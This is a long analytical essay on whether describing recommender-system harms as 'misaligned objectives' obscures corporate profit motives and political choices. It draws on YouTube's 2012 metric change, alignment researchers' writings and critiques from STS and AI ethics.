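# The argument that calling recommender harms "misaligned objectives" hides business and political choices

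## What a recommender optimizes, and what it means to call its objective misaligned

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the videos listed beside a video player. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all use recommender systems. Critics have blamed these systems for clickbait, compulsive use, political hostility and the spread of falsehoods. Even people who agree that a given harm is real disagree about what kind of fault it is.

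Many AI researchers treat the harms of recommender systems as a problem of alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. They say a feed maximizes engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time, and that engagement is a poor stand-in for what people value. Critics from AI ethics and from science and technology studies (STS, which studies how technology and social and political choices shape each other) reply that the companies chose engagement knowingly, because it is profitable. In their view, calling the objective "misspecified" makes a dispute over profit and power sound like an engineering fault. Both sides are talking about the quantity that the software maximizes, which is simple.

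### How a feed gets its order

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote a guide to these systems for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre at Columbia University that works on free expression. The procedure he describes is short. Software first cuts the pool of available posts down to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learned model then estimates, for one user and one post, the probability of each action the user might take. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

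score = (weight₁ × probability of action 1) + (weight₂ × probability of action 2) + …

This sum is the ranking objective. X (2026) gives the same formula in the documentation for its "For You" feed and lists fifteen predicted actions, from liking and replying to pausing over a post. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them moves down. Meta says that Facebook similarly gathers the posts a person could see, uses thousands of signals to make predictions, and combines the predictions into a "relevance score". More than 100 models make these predictions, and some estimate how a user would answer a survey rather than what the user would click.

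To see what the weights do, suppose a feed predicts only likes and comments. For a certain user, Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while Post B has a 4% chance of each.

| Weight on a like | Weight on a comment | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | A |
| 1 | 15 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 | B |

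The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both rows. B ranks first only because somebody decided that a comment should count for fifteen likes. Any weight above two likes would also put B ahead of A. Negative weights can change the order too. If B has a 1% chance of drawing a report, and the company sets the weight on reports at −50, B's score drops by 0.50 to 0.14, below A again. The model estimates what people will do, but behavioural data can't determine how much each action ought to count unless someone first says what the weights are for.

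Real weights are about as lopsided as the invented ones. In 2023, Twitter (now X) published parts of its ranking code, along with some of the weights. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter kept these weights separate from the code because staff adjusted them so often, and had already changed them once since the release. When X published new code in January 2026, it left the weights out, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" was also essentially a change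 to hand-chosen weights.

Before a company sets any weights in the formula, it chooses which actions to predict. X's fifteen predictions all concern what a user does at or near the moment of seeing a post, so no setting of the weights can directly reward how the user feels the next day about an evening spent on X. The formula also assumes one fixed set of weights, which some companies deny having. In a September 2026 interview reported in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, said that the weighting differs between people, and for the same person between a phone and a television. YouTube gave no figures to support this. Even if he is right, someone still chooses the long-run quantity that the varying weights serve. Beaupré named one such quantity, which is whether people come back and feel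 that YouTube delivered.

Choosing a recommender's weights also doesn't fully determine its results, because posters adapt to whatever gets rewarded, users respond to what the posters make, and the model retrains on those responses. Narayanan argues in his first Knight First Amendment Institute essay that engineers have very little control over the effects of their own ranking systems. If so, some harms would surprise the people who set the weights. But that is a much weaker excuse for a company that has measured the effect and kept the weights anyway.

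### Proxies and principals

According to Narayanan, companies use engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. A company may care about advertising revenue, keeping users happy, and perhaps civic goals, but none of these helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody can measure what that single choice contributes to revenue next year. Clicks and comments can be measured immediately for every post.

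Whether the metric a recommender optimizes is a "bad proxy" depends on which goal it is supposed to represent. The company wants revenue. A user may want to be happy, to be informed, or to spend less time on the phone. Civic goals concern people who may never open the app. A metric can track revenue well and the other goals badly.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, the entity that creates, runs and controls it, whatever its effects on others. For a feed, the operator is the company or owner that runs the recommender and decides its ranking objective. The system has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. Korinek and Balwit trace misalignment to three steps: the principal, meaning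 whoever delegates the task, has to work out what it wants, convey that to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions, but a system that gets through all three has satisfied only the principal.

In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a man named Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarization, and does not change course. They class this as a failure of social alignment, since the system achieved exactly the goal Mark gave it. They later retell the story to illustrate direct alignment, and in that version Mark is dismayed by what he discovers. The instruction to maximize engagement is word for word the same in both versions, so the problem is classified differently only because Mark reacts differently.

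The two versions correspond to a specification error and a conflict of interest, and the rest of the argument depends on telling these apart. A specification error is a ranking objective that fails to achieve what the operator who chose it wanted. A conflict of interest, here, is a ranking objective that serves the operator but harms users or others. A rough test is whether an operator that knew all of the objective's effects would want a different one for its own sake. If so, the objective contains an error, and better measurement or engineering may be enough to fix it. If not, a more accurate metric gives the operator more of what it already wanted, so a remedy has to change the operator's incentives or powers. Korinek and Balwit draw much the same practical line, looking to more robust implementation for failures of direct alignment and to governance (norms, laws, markets) for failures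 of social alignment.

A company is less unified than Mark, though. Only some of its staff are dismayed, and it can want both growth this quarter and a good reputation in ten years. The same objective can serve one of those aims and damage the other. Outsiders also can't measure dismay. They can sometimes find out what people in the company knew and what the company did next, which is better evidence of its aim than any statement of regret.

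The claim that "the objective is misaligned" has no definite meaning until somebody names the principal whose goals the objective fails to serve. It may mean that engineers failed to hit the company's target, or that they hit it and other people were harmed. The literature doesn't always make clear which. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, define alignment by reference to the principal on whose behalf a system acts, then set the goal of aligning recommendations with users, system designers and society as a whole. They recognize that the interests of these groups can conflict, and say later in the paper that real systems must trade off between users, producers and the operator. But a reader can't tell from the word "misaligned" alone whose goals were missed. Much of the quarrel comes from this ambiguity. Critics who take the word to mean "the company made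 a mistake" find it far too kind to the company, and people who use it to mean "the company's goal is bad for the public" don't see what the critics are objecting to.

Users are not automatically the right principal either. In YouTube's account of its recommendations, Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director at the company, acknowledged that a viewer might report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but said that YouTube would still rather not recommend them. Demoting those videos is a misalignment if the objective is that viewer's stated satisfaction. Goodrow defends the demotion by appealing to society's interests, although society did not appoint YouTube to act on its behalf.

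### YouTube's change of metric in 2012

The clearest documented specification error also comes from YouTube. Until the spring of 2012, YouTube chose its related and recommended videos by the number of clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. The announcement said that time watched would become more prominent in the ranking, though clicks would still count.

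The problem with relying on clicks had become clear over the previous year. When Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, the team put views above everything else and had set machine learning to maximize clicks. Views rose sharply, and in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* he explained why. A user looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the punch. The user would then try one video after another. Each one added a view, so the team's metric improved even when users didn't find what they wanted. Later in 2012 YouTube told creators that the old system had favoured videos that were good at attracting clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

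The switch came in mid-March, and daily views fell by about 20% almost immediately. Time spent watching rose, and YouTube said the increase was immediate. By May the average had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, according to figures Business Insider took from the trade magazine Adweek. YouTube extended the change to its search results later that year and summed up the test results as "less clicking, more watching".

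This fits the definition because clickbait hurt the company as well as its viewers. YouTube made more money when people stayed, because longer videos gave it more chances to insert advertisements and longer visits meant more advertisements overall. It also wanted to compete with television. YouTube noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day, and that the site had a lot of growing to do to become the most important medium in more people's lives. Clicks were a bad proxy for that ambition, and YouTube dropped them without being forced to, accepting an alarming fall in its best-known public metric.

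Nearly all of this evidence comes from YouTube or from an interview with the engineer responsible, and both had reason to present the change as serving viewers. The commercial motive makes their account more believable because it explains why the company would act without outside pressure. It also limits what the case can prove, because YouTube fixed the metric to match its own aim, and viewers benefited to the extent that they too wanted fewer misleading thumbnails.

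Watch time is a much less comfortable example when the two aims conflict. Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Goodrow later wrote for YouTube that not all viewing time is equal, citing his own late nights watching random videos. The company responded with surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts viewing time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five stars, and it trains a model to predict the ratings of the great majority who never fill in a survey. Whether overvaluing late-night viewing was a second specification error depends on what viewers do when they regret it. If they gradually stop watching, that hurts YouTube, which then has its own reason to fix the measure. If they keep coming back, each regretted evening brings in advertising revenue, and the fault begins to look like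 a conflict of interest. The surveys suggest that YouTube saw some value in the correction, but outsiders can't say how far it goes without knowing how heavily the ranking weighs predicted satisfaction against viewing time.

Even the 2012 repair hurt some creators. Goodrow remembered a call from one who had quit his job to make videos, which Goodrow described as misleading, and now feared for his mortgage. Few people will feel that YouTube owed him the old formula, but his income depended on a metric that someone else could change, as did every honest creator's on the site.

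### Depoliticization

The critics' charge is one of depoliticization, an idea with a history outside computing. Depoliticization means presenting a matter of contested interests and power as a technical or personal one, so that it drops out of public dispute. The anthropologist James Ferguson gave the idea its best-known form in *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), a study of development projects in Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa. World Bank planners in the 1970s described Lesotho as an isolated peasant economy, held back by poor farming methods and a lack of roads and markets. Ferguson pointed out that men from Lesotho had worked in South African mines for generations and that their wages supported much of the countryside. The causes of poverty there included apartheid's labour system and the conduct of Lesotho's own government. A development agency could change neither,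 but it could supply roads, livestock schemes and agricultural advice, so its planners described Lesotho's problems as ones that such projects could solve.

The project Ferguson studied in the mountain district of Thaba-Tseka largely failed to improve farming, but it left a road and a much larger government presence in an area where the government had opponents. This was a political result, although the programme was presented as having nothing to do with politics. Ferguson did not claim that anyone had planned it. Most of the people involved were sincere, and the outcome did not depend on their motives.

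Tania Li, also an anthropologist, took up the theme in *The Will to Improve* (2007), a study of a long series of schemes to improve people's lives in the highlands of Sulawesi, Indonesia. She uses the term "rendering technical" for how experts draw a boundary around a problem, break it into parts and describe the parts in terms that fit the remedies they can provide. They tend to leave out relations between groups, such as who took the land that the poor no longer have, and focus on the skills and habits of the poor. Li insists that this can fail. The people whom experts propose to improve may reject the diagnosis and reopen the question, as farmers in her study did when they occupied part of a national park.

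Applied to recommender systems, this literature supports a more exact charge than "engineers ignore politics". The charge concerns the effect of a description, so it can hold even if alignment researchers are sincere. It is also partly about factual accuracy. Ferguson complained in part that the planners had Lesotho wrong because they left out the mines, which explained more than the farming methods did. A description does not depoliticize just by being technical. In 2011, calling clicks a poor measure of viewing omitted little that mattered, because the company and its viewers had the same interest. Applied to a company that had measured a harm, worked out the cost of a remedy and rejected it, the same phrase would omit the fact that best explains why the harm continued.

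### Three questions for each case

Three questions help determine which of these a given feed resembles. The first is whose aim the objective served. Revenue figures, internal targets and any record of how the company's own metrics changed when it tried an alternative help answer this. The second is what the operator knew, and when. An effect is strong evidence about the operator's priorities if staff had reported it to management, but weak evidence if nobody had measured it. The third is who could change the objective. This might be an engineering team, a chief executive, a single owner, a regulator or the users, and it can differ from who was formally responsible.

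YouTube's click objective fairly clearly served the makers of misleading videos. For a while it also raised a headline number that pleased the company, but it did not serve the company's larger aim. Goodrow's team understood this in 2011 and acted on it in March 2012. People at YouTube had the power to change the objective, while creators read about the decision on a company blog a few days before it took effect.

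## The researchers who describe recommender harms as an alignment problem

YouTube's click metric failed because a misleading thumbnail could fool a viewer. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping advanced AI under human control, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a more worrying problem, in which the software gets more clicks by changing the viewer.

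### Software that changes its users

Murray quotes the core of this short passage in *Algorithms That Change Us*. Russell grants that the algorithms behind social media feeds aren't particularly intelligent, but says they can affect the whole world because they influence billions of people. Designers typically build them to maximize clicks. Russell argues that the software will do this by making users more predictable, instead of finding items that each user likes, since it is easier to pick items that a predictable person will click. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he says, so the software pushes users towards extremes.

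An invented example shows how this could increase clicks. Suppose a woman with mixed political tastes clicks on 30 of every 100 posts a feed picks for her, and a committed partisan clicks on 50. Suppose too that three weeks of partisan posts would make her a partisan, but that she would click on only 20 in 100 during those weeks. If she sees 100 posts a day, the feed loses 210 clicks over the three weeks. Afterwards it gains 20 clicks a day, so it more than recovers the loss on the eleventh day. A feed that counts future clicks would therefore show her the partisan posts, while one that ranks each post by the chance of an immediate click would not.

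*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field by 21 researchers and practitioners, reports that most real feeds are of the short-sighted kind. It treats Russell's effect as a particular concern for reinforcement learning, a method that trains software to choose sequences of actions for a long-run reward. Some companies have used this method in recommenders, mostly to raise engagement over longer periods. A short-sighted feed might still narrow people's tastes by accident, if it shows them more of what they clicked, they come to like it more, and the model retrains on the result. Several teams have produced such polarizing shifts in simulations, but the evidence from real platforms was mixed when the survey appeared. One study that tracked people from 2016 to 2019 found that far-right viewing on YouTube matched broader patterns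 across the web, including on sites with no recommender. Russell presented the effect as typical behaviour, but other researchers had shown it mainly in simulations.

Russell acknowledges the commercial motive for seeking clicks, saying that a more predictable user generates more revenue. But he draws a lesson about how objectives are specified, comparing such systems to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he holds that nobody can list every human goal in a reward function and weight each one correctly, so he would rather build machines that start out unsure what people want and keep learning it from them. That is a sensible approach for an operator that wants its users to do well but can't fully specify that goal. It does much less about an operator that wants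 revenue, because the operator decides whose preferences the machine learns.

Others in AI safety have started from the same mechanism and written more bluntly about the profit motive. In slides for an AI safety workshop, Franklin (2022) also argued that recommenders make users more predictable. He called the changes in users' preferences often unintended but favourable to the systems' owners, and wrote that the algorithms were designed to make money for those owners by keeping people online longer, and were doing so. Even an operator that didn't plan an effect can have a conflict of interest once it notices that the effect is profitable.

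### Why companies had not already fixed it

Russell used social media to illustrate a danger from more capable machines. In May 2019 Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that recommenders deserved work in their own right. They published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, who call a problem worth choosing a "cause area". They estimated that people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, and that if better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life every year. They also hoped researchers could use recommenders to practise alignment methods on real users before anyone needed those methods for human-level AI. Vendrov warned that he had very low confidence in the scores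 they based on such figures.

These researchers define alignment with respect to one principal, the user. An aligned recommender would serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to think, which may differ from what they click on. This definition specifies whose interests count, which much of the literature leaves ambiguous, but it leaves out people who never use the service.

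Vendrov and Nixon then asked why a rich industry hadn't already built aligned recommenders. If such systems were valuable and easy to make, some company would be selling them. So at least one of three explanations had to be true: aligned recommenders weren't worth much money, they were extremely hard to build, or they were a public good. A public good benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it, so no single company has enough reason to pay. Vendrov and Nixon chose a combination of the last two explanations. In their model, aligned recommenders were inevitable, because companies would invest heavily once somebody showed that they were practical and profitable. A research field of perhaps 10 to 30 people, working for three to five years, might bring that moment three years closer.

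Vendrov and Nixon set aside the possibility that aligned recommenders aren't worth much money, which is close to what the critics believe. If a feed that served its users well earned less than the present one, companies would have good reason not to adopt it, even after a research breakthrough. Vendrov and Nixon offered little argument against this beyond an analogy with AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular for recognizing images. Google hadn't invented or funded AlexNet, but it invested heavily once the method had proved itself. The analogy is weak because Google had nothing to gain from worse image recognition, whereas a company that sells advertising may well gain from a feed that holds people longer than they would like.

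Vendrov and Nixon did consider business incentives in this essay, so the usual criticism needs adjusting. They bet that those incentives would come to favour users, and put the chance that their model was badly wrong at around 30%. The remedies they considered plausible included stronger incentives for companies, through media pressure or regulation.

Some readers challenged the bet in the comments. One suggested that Facebook could use existing technology to offer a switch that turns off inflammatory political news, and that the obstacle was money. The commenter wrote that recommenders had no good source of revenue except advertising, which rewards a company for keeping people on its site as long as possible. The big services might also have a near-monopoly on their own content, in which case users who wanted a better feed could not get one elsewhere.

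Vendrov answered that about 99% of users never touch such switches, partly because they don't trust a filter to understand what they mean. He thought most companies would adopt a well-tested measure of user value even if it slowed short-term growth, citing Twitter's call for research on the "health" of its conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news. Neither example shows that a company would knowingly keep a better metric that lost it money. He also rejected the monopoly theory, saying that the services were competing for people's time and that a real monopolist might behave better because it could leave the race for "monetisable eyeballs". That is a fair correction to the commenter, but it blames the business at least as much as the monopoly theory does, since the first company to stop competing for attention would lose out to its rivals.

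An engineer who had worked on Netflix's recommender raised a different objection, saying it was unclear what misalignment meant in practice. The engineer argued that the system was already aligned in a basic sense, because everyone would prefer its recommendations to a random list. Without a way to measure anything more ambitious, the engineer said, nobody could tell whether a change made the system better. Another reader proposed, as a minimal standard, that a recommender is aligned if its users are better off because it exists. That reader had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they made the reader watch more than they wanted to.

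The engineer replied that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix recommended what people say they want, more of them might cancel, and the engineer didn't know whether that would mean they truly preferred to live without Netflix. But the engineer thought Netflix had little reason to mislead itself about this, because it earned money from subscriptions and gained nothing directly from extra hours of viewing. On this view, Netflix would be misaligned only if people's spending failed to match what they wanted.

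This argument from the business model comes from the person in the discussion closest to the engineering. If it is right, the same ranking method could be fairly harmless at a subscription service and harmful at one that sells advertising. The argument isn't conclusive, because people keep paying for things they regret. Another commenter complained that Netflix had once helped him find good films by predicting his ratings, but had since moved to metrics that served him less well. The engineer's question about measurement still applies to the critics as much as to the alignment researchers, because anyone who says that a company sacrificed its users' interests needs some way to tell what those interests were.

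One late commenter raised the political objection that the algorithms were already doing what their creators intended, so the problem was one of coordination and politics. Another reader doubted that there was a serious problem at all. This reader checked the links supporting the essay's claims of harm and found two news articles, a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper on phones and thinking that gave no particular reason to blame recommenders. Vendrov agreed that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", and he added a note to the essay in 2021. His concession matters for the political objection too, because nobody can fairly accuse a company of knowingly choosing a harm without decent evidence that the harm exists.

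### How a correction gets made inside a company

The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues, whose definition of alignment covers users, designers and society, describes how companies had repaired their recommenders in practice. Vendrov and Nixon were among its authors, although their employer had their names withheld from earlier published versions. The repairs follow a common pattern with three phases, which clickbait illustrates well:

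1. Identification: designers notice that misleading videos draw people in for short periods, and they define "clickbait".
2. Operationalization: they find a procedure for detecting it, usually by paying people to label examples and training a model on the labels.
3. Adjustment: they change the ranking so that users see less of it. They can add clickbait to what the model trains against, favour product changes that reduce it, or demote individual items.

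Stray and colleagues criticize companies for reacting to one problem at a time, often after it has spread. Part of their criticism is about power. Designers have to notice a problem before anyone works on it, so the process favours their own moral views and the problems that affect them and their friends. The proposed remedies include better measures of well-being, more direct control for users, and asking people to judge a month of recommendations after some reflection. Stray and colleagues also want the people a system affects to help design it. They cite a food donation service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own priorities. The models then voted on how to match donations with deliveries. The participants thought the result was fairer, and the distribution of food improved.

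However, nobody in that example stood to lose advertising revenue. The critics' charge fits best here, because the paper discusses designers' influence in some detail but never mentions advertising or revenue. None of the three phases includes a decision about whether the company will accept the cost of a repair. A designer might identify a problem, measure it and build a working adjustment, and an executive might then reject it. Someone who knew the industry only from this paper would expect the problem to be fixed.

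The 2022 survey by Stray and colleagues partly fills the gap. It describes an imaginary news service trying to show readers a wider range of political views, and divides the work into seven steps instead of three. By the fifth step, the team has a working version of the new ranking and has tested it on a small group of users. If engagement has dropped, staff have to negotiate over whether the extra diversity is worth the loss. The sixth step sets limits to keep later changes, perhaps by other teams, from undoing the improvement unnoticed. Some of the researchers had worked on large recommenders, and they describe these steps as typical of their experience but note that companies publish little about the real process. They don't say how such negotiations usually end or who makes the final decision.

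Stray and colleagues say in their survey that better recommendations often don't translate directly into money, and that even services that live on advertising often use one recommender to choose content and another to choose advertisements, each with its own objective. This corrects the idea that a feed simply ranks posts by how much they earn, but the commercial motive remains, since a feed that keeps people scrolling creates more places for advertisements. They also note that researchers have found broadcast television habit-forming, even though it shows everyone the same programmes. This is evidence against blaming personalization alone, but much weaker evidence against blaming advertising, which also paid for a good deal of television.

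Six of the survey's 21 authors worked for Meta, Google or Spotify. That doesn't make the survey wrong, and it probably explains why it includes the account of internal negotiation. But its closing list of eight open problems, which runs from better measurements to controls that people would use, doesn't include the way these companies make money. The nearest item is the lack of an agreed process for deciding whose values count and how to settle trade-offs. The survey does acknowledge that operators may have a conflict of interest, but in a discussion of who should choose the data that companies disclose.

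### "Values" and "harms"

People had asked Stray and colleagues why they framed their 2022 survey around values rather than harms. They answered that the difference is sometimes only one of wording, since a harm arises when a recommender goes against somebody's values. They also thought that a focus on harm was too narrow, because a recommender can do good as well, for instance by helping people learn or stay in touch. Their best reason is technical. An engineer who knows that a news feed shouldn't promote falsehoods still doesn't know which true stories to put first. A ranking system needs something to maximize, so anyone who tells a company to stop maximizing engagement should also give some idea of what to maximize instead.

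This is hard to dispute as a point about design, but the words "harm" and "value" lead people to ask different questions. When people talk about a harm, they tend to ask who caused it, who knew, and what those responsible owe the people they hurt. The survey uses "value" to mean anything a person or group considers important in life, and the platform is one of the groups whose values designers have to balance. Usefulness, the first value on the survey's list, includes usefulness to the operator, and Stray and colleagues say that every recommender must have some of it. A company's interest in revenue can then be discussed on the same footing as a teenager's interest in sleep. The researchers recognize that such interests conflict, but their vocabulary makes it easier to describe the conflict as a trade-off for designers than as something one party did to another.

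The survey discusses the European Union's Digital Services Act, then still a proposal, which would require very large platforms to assess certain risks every year and reduce them. Stray and colleagues find this approach rather narrow, because it deals only with potential harms and usually takes effect after a company has built its system. They would like companies to consider values during design. Designing for good ends from the start does sound better than repairing damage, but a regulator can more easily require a company to reduce a defined harm than to serve a contested good, and may be more justified in doing so. The two approaches can work together, as long as talk of values doesn't become a reason to delay the question of responsibility.

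### Alignment arguments that start from the incentive

Some writers in the alignment tradition start with the business model. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter*, an essay from the time of Elon Musk's 2022 bid to buy Twitter, argues mostly from economics. According to its subtitle, the problem with social media is misaligned recommendation systems, "not free speech". Read alone, the subtitle looks like a perfect example of what the critics complain about, since it moves a public argument from politics to software.

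It begins with the value of selecting and organizing information, which newspapers and broadcasters did for centuries. Well-chosen news benefits many people who never pay for it, because readers pass it on and a society works better when its citizens are better informed. A media company can collect only a small part of that benefit as income, and it has long relied on advertising to pay for the rest. Newspapers also earned less than they were worth to the public, but professional norms made editors care about some things that didn't pay. Social media companies replaced editors with recommenders that maximize engagement, which closely tracks advertising revenue. That objective leaves out costs to the public, such as polarization or misinformation, which economists call externalities because they fall on people outside the transaction.

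In terms that Korinek and Balwit also use, the essay finds that Twitter's recommender seemed to have direct alignment, because it kept people engaged, but fell short on social alignment. The essay criticizes the company's aim, and it would be unfair to accuse Brookings of overlooking profit. The phrase about free speech is also defensible, because permission to post means little if the ranking never shows the post to anyone. Whoever sets the ranking objective therefore has a lot of power over speech, however few posts the company deletes.

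The essay's remedies are less forceful than its diagnosis. It calls for social media companies to disclose their objectives, give weight to broader social aims, keep humans involved in recommendation decisions, and do more to verify that users are real people. It also proposes requiring companies to bear the costs they impose on others, which would change their incentives, but it says the best way to do this isn't yet clear. It ends with the hope that Musk will live up to his social responsibility. If advertising revenue caused the problem, an owner's goodwill is a fragile solution. The essay also says little about who should choose the social aims, beyond advising against letting governments alone decide how platforms moderate content.

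Lerman (2026) still uses the vocabulary of alignment in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, defining functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between what algorithms optimize and what people want, need or value. She traces it to three mechanisms. First, quick emotional reactions are easier to observe and predict than considered judgments, so software that learns from behaviour learns mostly from those reactions. Second, what the software shows people affects what they do next, which becomes new training data. Third, across millions of users, these loops can produce results that nobody chose, such as growing hostility between political camps.

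One of Lerman's examples supports the technical account more than any of the commercial ones. In the MusicLab experiment, published in 2006, researchers asked people to judge songs by unknown artists and ranked the songs by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A song that got a few early downloads rose in the list, which brought it more attention and downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but they differed between runs of the experiment, and their quality, measured separately, was a poor guide to their success. The researchers had no advertisers, so abolishing advertising wouldn't have fixed the ranking, which also didn't adapt to individual users. Popularity was a bad proxy for quality, and the feedback made it worse. The experiment doesn't show that social media causes polarization or depression, and Lerman accepts that researchers still dispute whether it causes mental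 illness.

Lerman calls the misalignment "functional, not intended", because the systems perform as designed. She is right that they are not malfunctioning. A system that predicts engagement perfectly and maximizes it has succeeded at its task, she writes, and better prediction could make matters worse. But "not intended" may be accurate only when a harm first appears, before the operator has studied it.

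In her conclusion, Lerman goes further than most of the earlier alignment texts. She argues that neither more data nor transparency alone will solve the problem, because people who understand how a feed affects them are still exposed to it. She calls for limits on optimization itself and for changing the incentives that make misalignment the easiest course for any platform competing for attention. She describes these as partly normative decisions about whose values the systems should serve, which answers much of the charge of depoliticization. Her research programme is more conventional, with surveys of what people want on reflection, experiments on alternative rankings, and methods for controlling feedback. She doesn't examine how advertising pays for attention or what a platform would lose if the rules changed, so a legislator persuaded by her argument would still have to find out whose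 revenue depends on the present design.

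## The argument that this description removes politics from view

An alignment researcher can describe a harmful feed accurately and at length without mentioning who owns it or how it makes money. Critics think this omission changes which remedies people favour. Those discussed here mostly write about related subjects, such as digital well-being or chatbots, so a reader has to piece together the argument about ranking objectives from their work.

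### Engagement as a measure of well-being

Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, come closest to the argument about feeds. They object to treating people's troubles with technology as a failure of self-control. Technology companies tell users to make their time online "time well spent", a phrase Mark Zuckerberg adopted, and even the companies' critics often give similar advice. Docherty and Biega think this advice suits the companies because it relieves them of serious responsibility and keeps people using their products.

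Docherty and Biega start with the technical question of whether engagement can stand in for well-being. They compare the usual measures of engagement with an eight-question test for internet addiction that psychologists adapted from one for gambling. Five "yes" answers indicate a problem. For each question, Docherty and Biega ask what a platform would see in its own data if a user's honest answer were yes.

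| Question (shortened) | What the platform would probably see |
|---|---|
| Do you keep thinking about the internet when offline? | Nothing |
| Do you need more and more time online to feel satisfied? | Longer visits, with satisfaction flat or falling |
| Have you repeatedly tried to cut down and failed? | Perhaps a long absence followed by heavy use |
| Do you feel restless or low when you try to cut down? | Nothing |
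| Do you stay online longer than you intended? | Usually nothing, since the platform doesn't know what you intended |
| Have you put a relationship, job or course at risk? | Nothing |
| Have you lied to others about how much you use it? | Nothing |
| Do you go online to escape problems or a low mood? | Mostly nothing, though a music service might guess your mood |

Only two of the eight signs of internet addiction are likely to show up in engagement data, and even those are ambiguous. A long absence followed by heavy use could be a relapse or a trip somewhere with a poor connection. Docherty and Biega reached these conclusions by reasoning, without data from real users, and they note that researchers still dispute whether internet addiction is a clinical disorder. But most of the signs concern life away from the screen, so it is hard to see how engagement data could reveal them.

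Two people can also use a platform in the same way while one's well-being improves and the other's declines. To tell them apart, the platform would need some view of what a good life is and detailed knowledge of each user's intentions and circumstances. Docherty and Biega don't recommend collecting that knowledge, because doing so would invade people's privacy and shift power further towards the platform. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to repair a feed by finding a better proxy, since measuring more closely what is good for users may require knowing more about them.

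An alignment researcher could accept the argument so far, because it shows only that engagement is a bad proxy. The political part of the argument concerns what even an accurate measure of individual behaviour would leave out. Docherty and Biega distinguish accounts of well-being based on pleasure, on a full and worthwhile life, and on social conditions, including income, housing, education, discrimination and access to health care. They cite research linking internet overuse to family stress, and excessive gaming to stress and low self-esteem. If someone plays games all night to avoid thinking about trouble at home, a game that shuts down at midnight does not resolve that trouble.

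Docherty and Biega argue that leaving these conditions out of a measure implies that they are unimportant, so people stop asking for them to change. Tania Li found something similar among development experts, who described poverty in terms of the skills of the poor and left out who had taken their land.

However, the argument doesn't fully apply to alignment. Docherty and Biega mainly criticize advice that puts the burden on users. Alignment researchers place the fault in the objective, which the company controls, so they have already shifted some responsibility from users to the company, as the critics want.

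Docherty and Biega's emphasis on social conditions could even help a company that runs a recommender. If users are unhappy because of low pay and bad housing, the company can say they were unhappy before they opened the app. Docherty and Biega would probably reply that the company profits from the same unequal society, and they suggest that designers should sometimes refuse to build a product or withdraw it from the market. But they don't examine any particular company's revenue or decisions, so we can't learn from their paper how much harm a different ranking objective would prevent.

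### Objections to alignment in general

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, question a basic assumption of alignment research, that human values already exist for a machine to discover. They criticize Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should start out unsure what people want and learn it from how people behave. The proposal makes sense under what they call normative uncertainty, when a right answer exists and the machine doesn't yet know it, but not under normative indeterminacy, when people have no agreed standard for the machine to learn.

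Dobbe and colleagues take the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, two options matter to a similar degree but are so different in kind that neither is better, yet they aren't exactly equal. Chang developed the idea for one person's decisions. They apply it to groups of people with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

Suppose a small town's feed has room for either family news or reports on the town council, and the residents disagree about which matters more. A model can learn from clicks which posts each resident tends to open, but not how much council news the town ought to see, because the residents haven't agreed on that. Whoever sets the ranking weights decides it for everyone, whether or not they see it as a decision.

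Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give people ways to object at every stage, including a real chance to leave a service and a real say if they stay. They note that people have come to depend on social media, which makes leaving harder and having a say more important. (Gilbert later helped develop Reward Reports, a proposal for documenting what a system optimizes.)

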